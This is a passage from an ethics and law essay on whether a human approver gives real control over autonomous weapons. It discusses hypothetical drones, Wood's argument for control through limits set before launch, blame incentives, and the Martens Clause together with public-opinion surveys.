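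For Drone C's approver, by contrast, p varies with what she sees on the video. If the two kinds of blame are equal, she refuses only when a target is more likely wrong than right. If blame for a wrongful strike is nine times as heavy, she refuses whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. That should save some bystanders when the video gives grounds for doubt, but it should also spare a larger number of valid targets.

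Expected blame therefore complements real control but can't replace it. Its effect also depends on who does the blaming. A lieutenant's superiors decide her next posting, so if they blame her mainly for slowing the campaign, B could be well below 1 whatever the public thinks of wrongful strikes.

The same reasoning applies to the people who gave her four seconds. They could have given her more time or raised the software's standard for proposing a target. If blame makes people more careful, blaming them would do more good than blaming the lieutenant, and a rule that shifts the blame to her could make the weapon more dangerous.

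### Control before launch

Wood (2026) argues that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when nobody can guide or stop it after launch, provided that people have limited in advance what it can do.

Some of these limits are physical. A drone with one grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Others concern when and where the weapon operates. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that identifies targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks may still be moving.

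Wood borrows a distinction between a "policy loop", in which people set the weapon's rules, and a "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. He points out that if control had to be immediate, anti-tank mines and long-range artillery would also be suspect. He accuses Article 36 and Human Rights Watch of proposing a disguised ban when they demand human control over individual attacks, because that standard would also prohibit many missile defences.

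By this standard, drones A and B could be equally well controlled. If the same commander confined both to one small square for twenty minutes with the same description of the target, the lieutenant's approval would add nothing that Wood counts as control. Wood is therefore objecting to judging a weapon by its approver, but his argument does not support requiring one. If anything, it supports the argument against bare requirements, since it implies that they regulate the wrong stage.

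Limits set before launch are also easier to check afterward. An investigator can read the size of the square and the length of the mission from a record, but can't tell from it whether an approver was paying attention. The Pentagon's directive already relies partly on such limits in its rule about time and area.

Wood's case is weaker for weapons that target people. Tanks have a distinctive sound and weight, and a commander can often find a place where nothing else resembles them. People are harder to tell apart, since one man in a blue hat looks much like another, and fighters often live among civilians. The limits that make an anti-tank weapon fairly safe may therefore not be enough to make an anti-personnel drone safe.

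Wood also requires little for control to count as meaningful. He argues that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still has meaningful control over it, even though she can't foresee where the bullets will land, and that she is exercising that control with gross negligence. Such control may be enough to hold her responsible, but it doesn't protect the people below. A weapon can therefore satisfy Wood's account and still be unacceptably dangerous, as he would presumably admit.

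Finally, Wood assumes that the people who develop and use these weapons are acting in good faith, since no rule would restrain those who ignore all rules. But the worry about nominal approvers concerns people who follow a rule with as little effort as possible. They could do the same with limits set before launch, for example by marking out an area the size of a province.

### Improving the requirement or dropping it

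Someone who accepts the case against a bare requirement could draw either of two opposite conclusions. One is that the army should drop the approver. If A and B kill the same number of people, removing the lieutenant spares her undeserved blame and frees her for more useful work, such as tracking where civilians are. It might also make the public more critical of the weapon, because the army could no longer cite a human approver.

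The other conclusion is that B should be turned into C by giving the approver more time and better information. This is easier if her post already exists and the weapon is already built to hold fire until she responds. An army that has built A would have to redesign it first.

Green recommends moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the plan. A military version could require an army to show legislators, in secret if necessary, how many planted false targets its approvers had caught. Adding B's lieutenant would not help the army meet this requirement, because she would fail the test.

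### The Martens Clause and the public conscience

Public acceptance of nominal oversight could also have legal consequences. In 1899, the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause for situations that the written laws of war do not cover. It keeps people protected by principles of international law that come from established custom, the laws of humanity and the demands of the public conscience. Some lawyers read the clause narrowly, as confirming that customary law still applies where treaties have gaps, while others think the public conscience can itself count against a new weapon.

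In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch relied on the Martens Clause to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter explains in Duck of Minerva that this argument led her to run her 2013 survey. When Michael Horowitz later asked Americans a similar question without extra context, 48 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Because support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, Horowitz thought it too early to claim that they violate the public conscience. He added that anyone who claims to speak for humanity should meet a high standard of proof.

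Carpenter replied that public opinion differs from public conscience. Opinion includes what people find useful, whereas conscience concerns what they find right. Some people will support torture if a pollster tells them it would stop a bomb, but she thinks this shows how people set moral concerns aside under pressure, not that their conscience permits torture.

Suppose a survey finds that most people accept drone B. If acceptance is the measure of public conscience, campaigners who cited polls to oppose autonomous weapons have lost the argument over B. They could reasonably reply that people accepted B because they imagined a careful officer, and that an uninformed answer doesn't express anyone's conscience. But the same objection applies to their own polls, because people who opposed autonomous weapons may have imagined a machine that shoots at everything that moves.

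It would be fairer to measure people's judgments right after they learn how both drones work. If informed people rejected B, the clause would support a demand for real control, at least on the broader reading. If they accepted B for its convenience, campaigners could still use Carpenter's distinction to argue that this was not a judgment of conscience. But if informed people sincerely judged B to be morally better than A, campaigners would have to accept that judgment or admit that they never meant to let the public decide.

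None of these results would make a nominal review lawful. The clause fills gaps in the written law but does not cancel existing duties, including the duty to verify targets as far as feasible. If a minute of clear video was available but the army gave the lieutenant only four seconds and a box, it may well have breached that duty, regardless of how many people approve of her being there.
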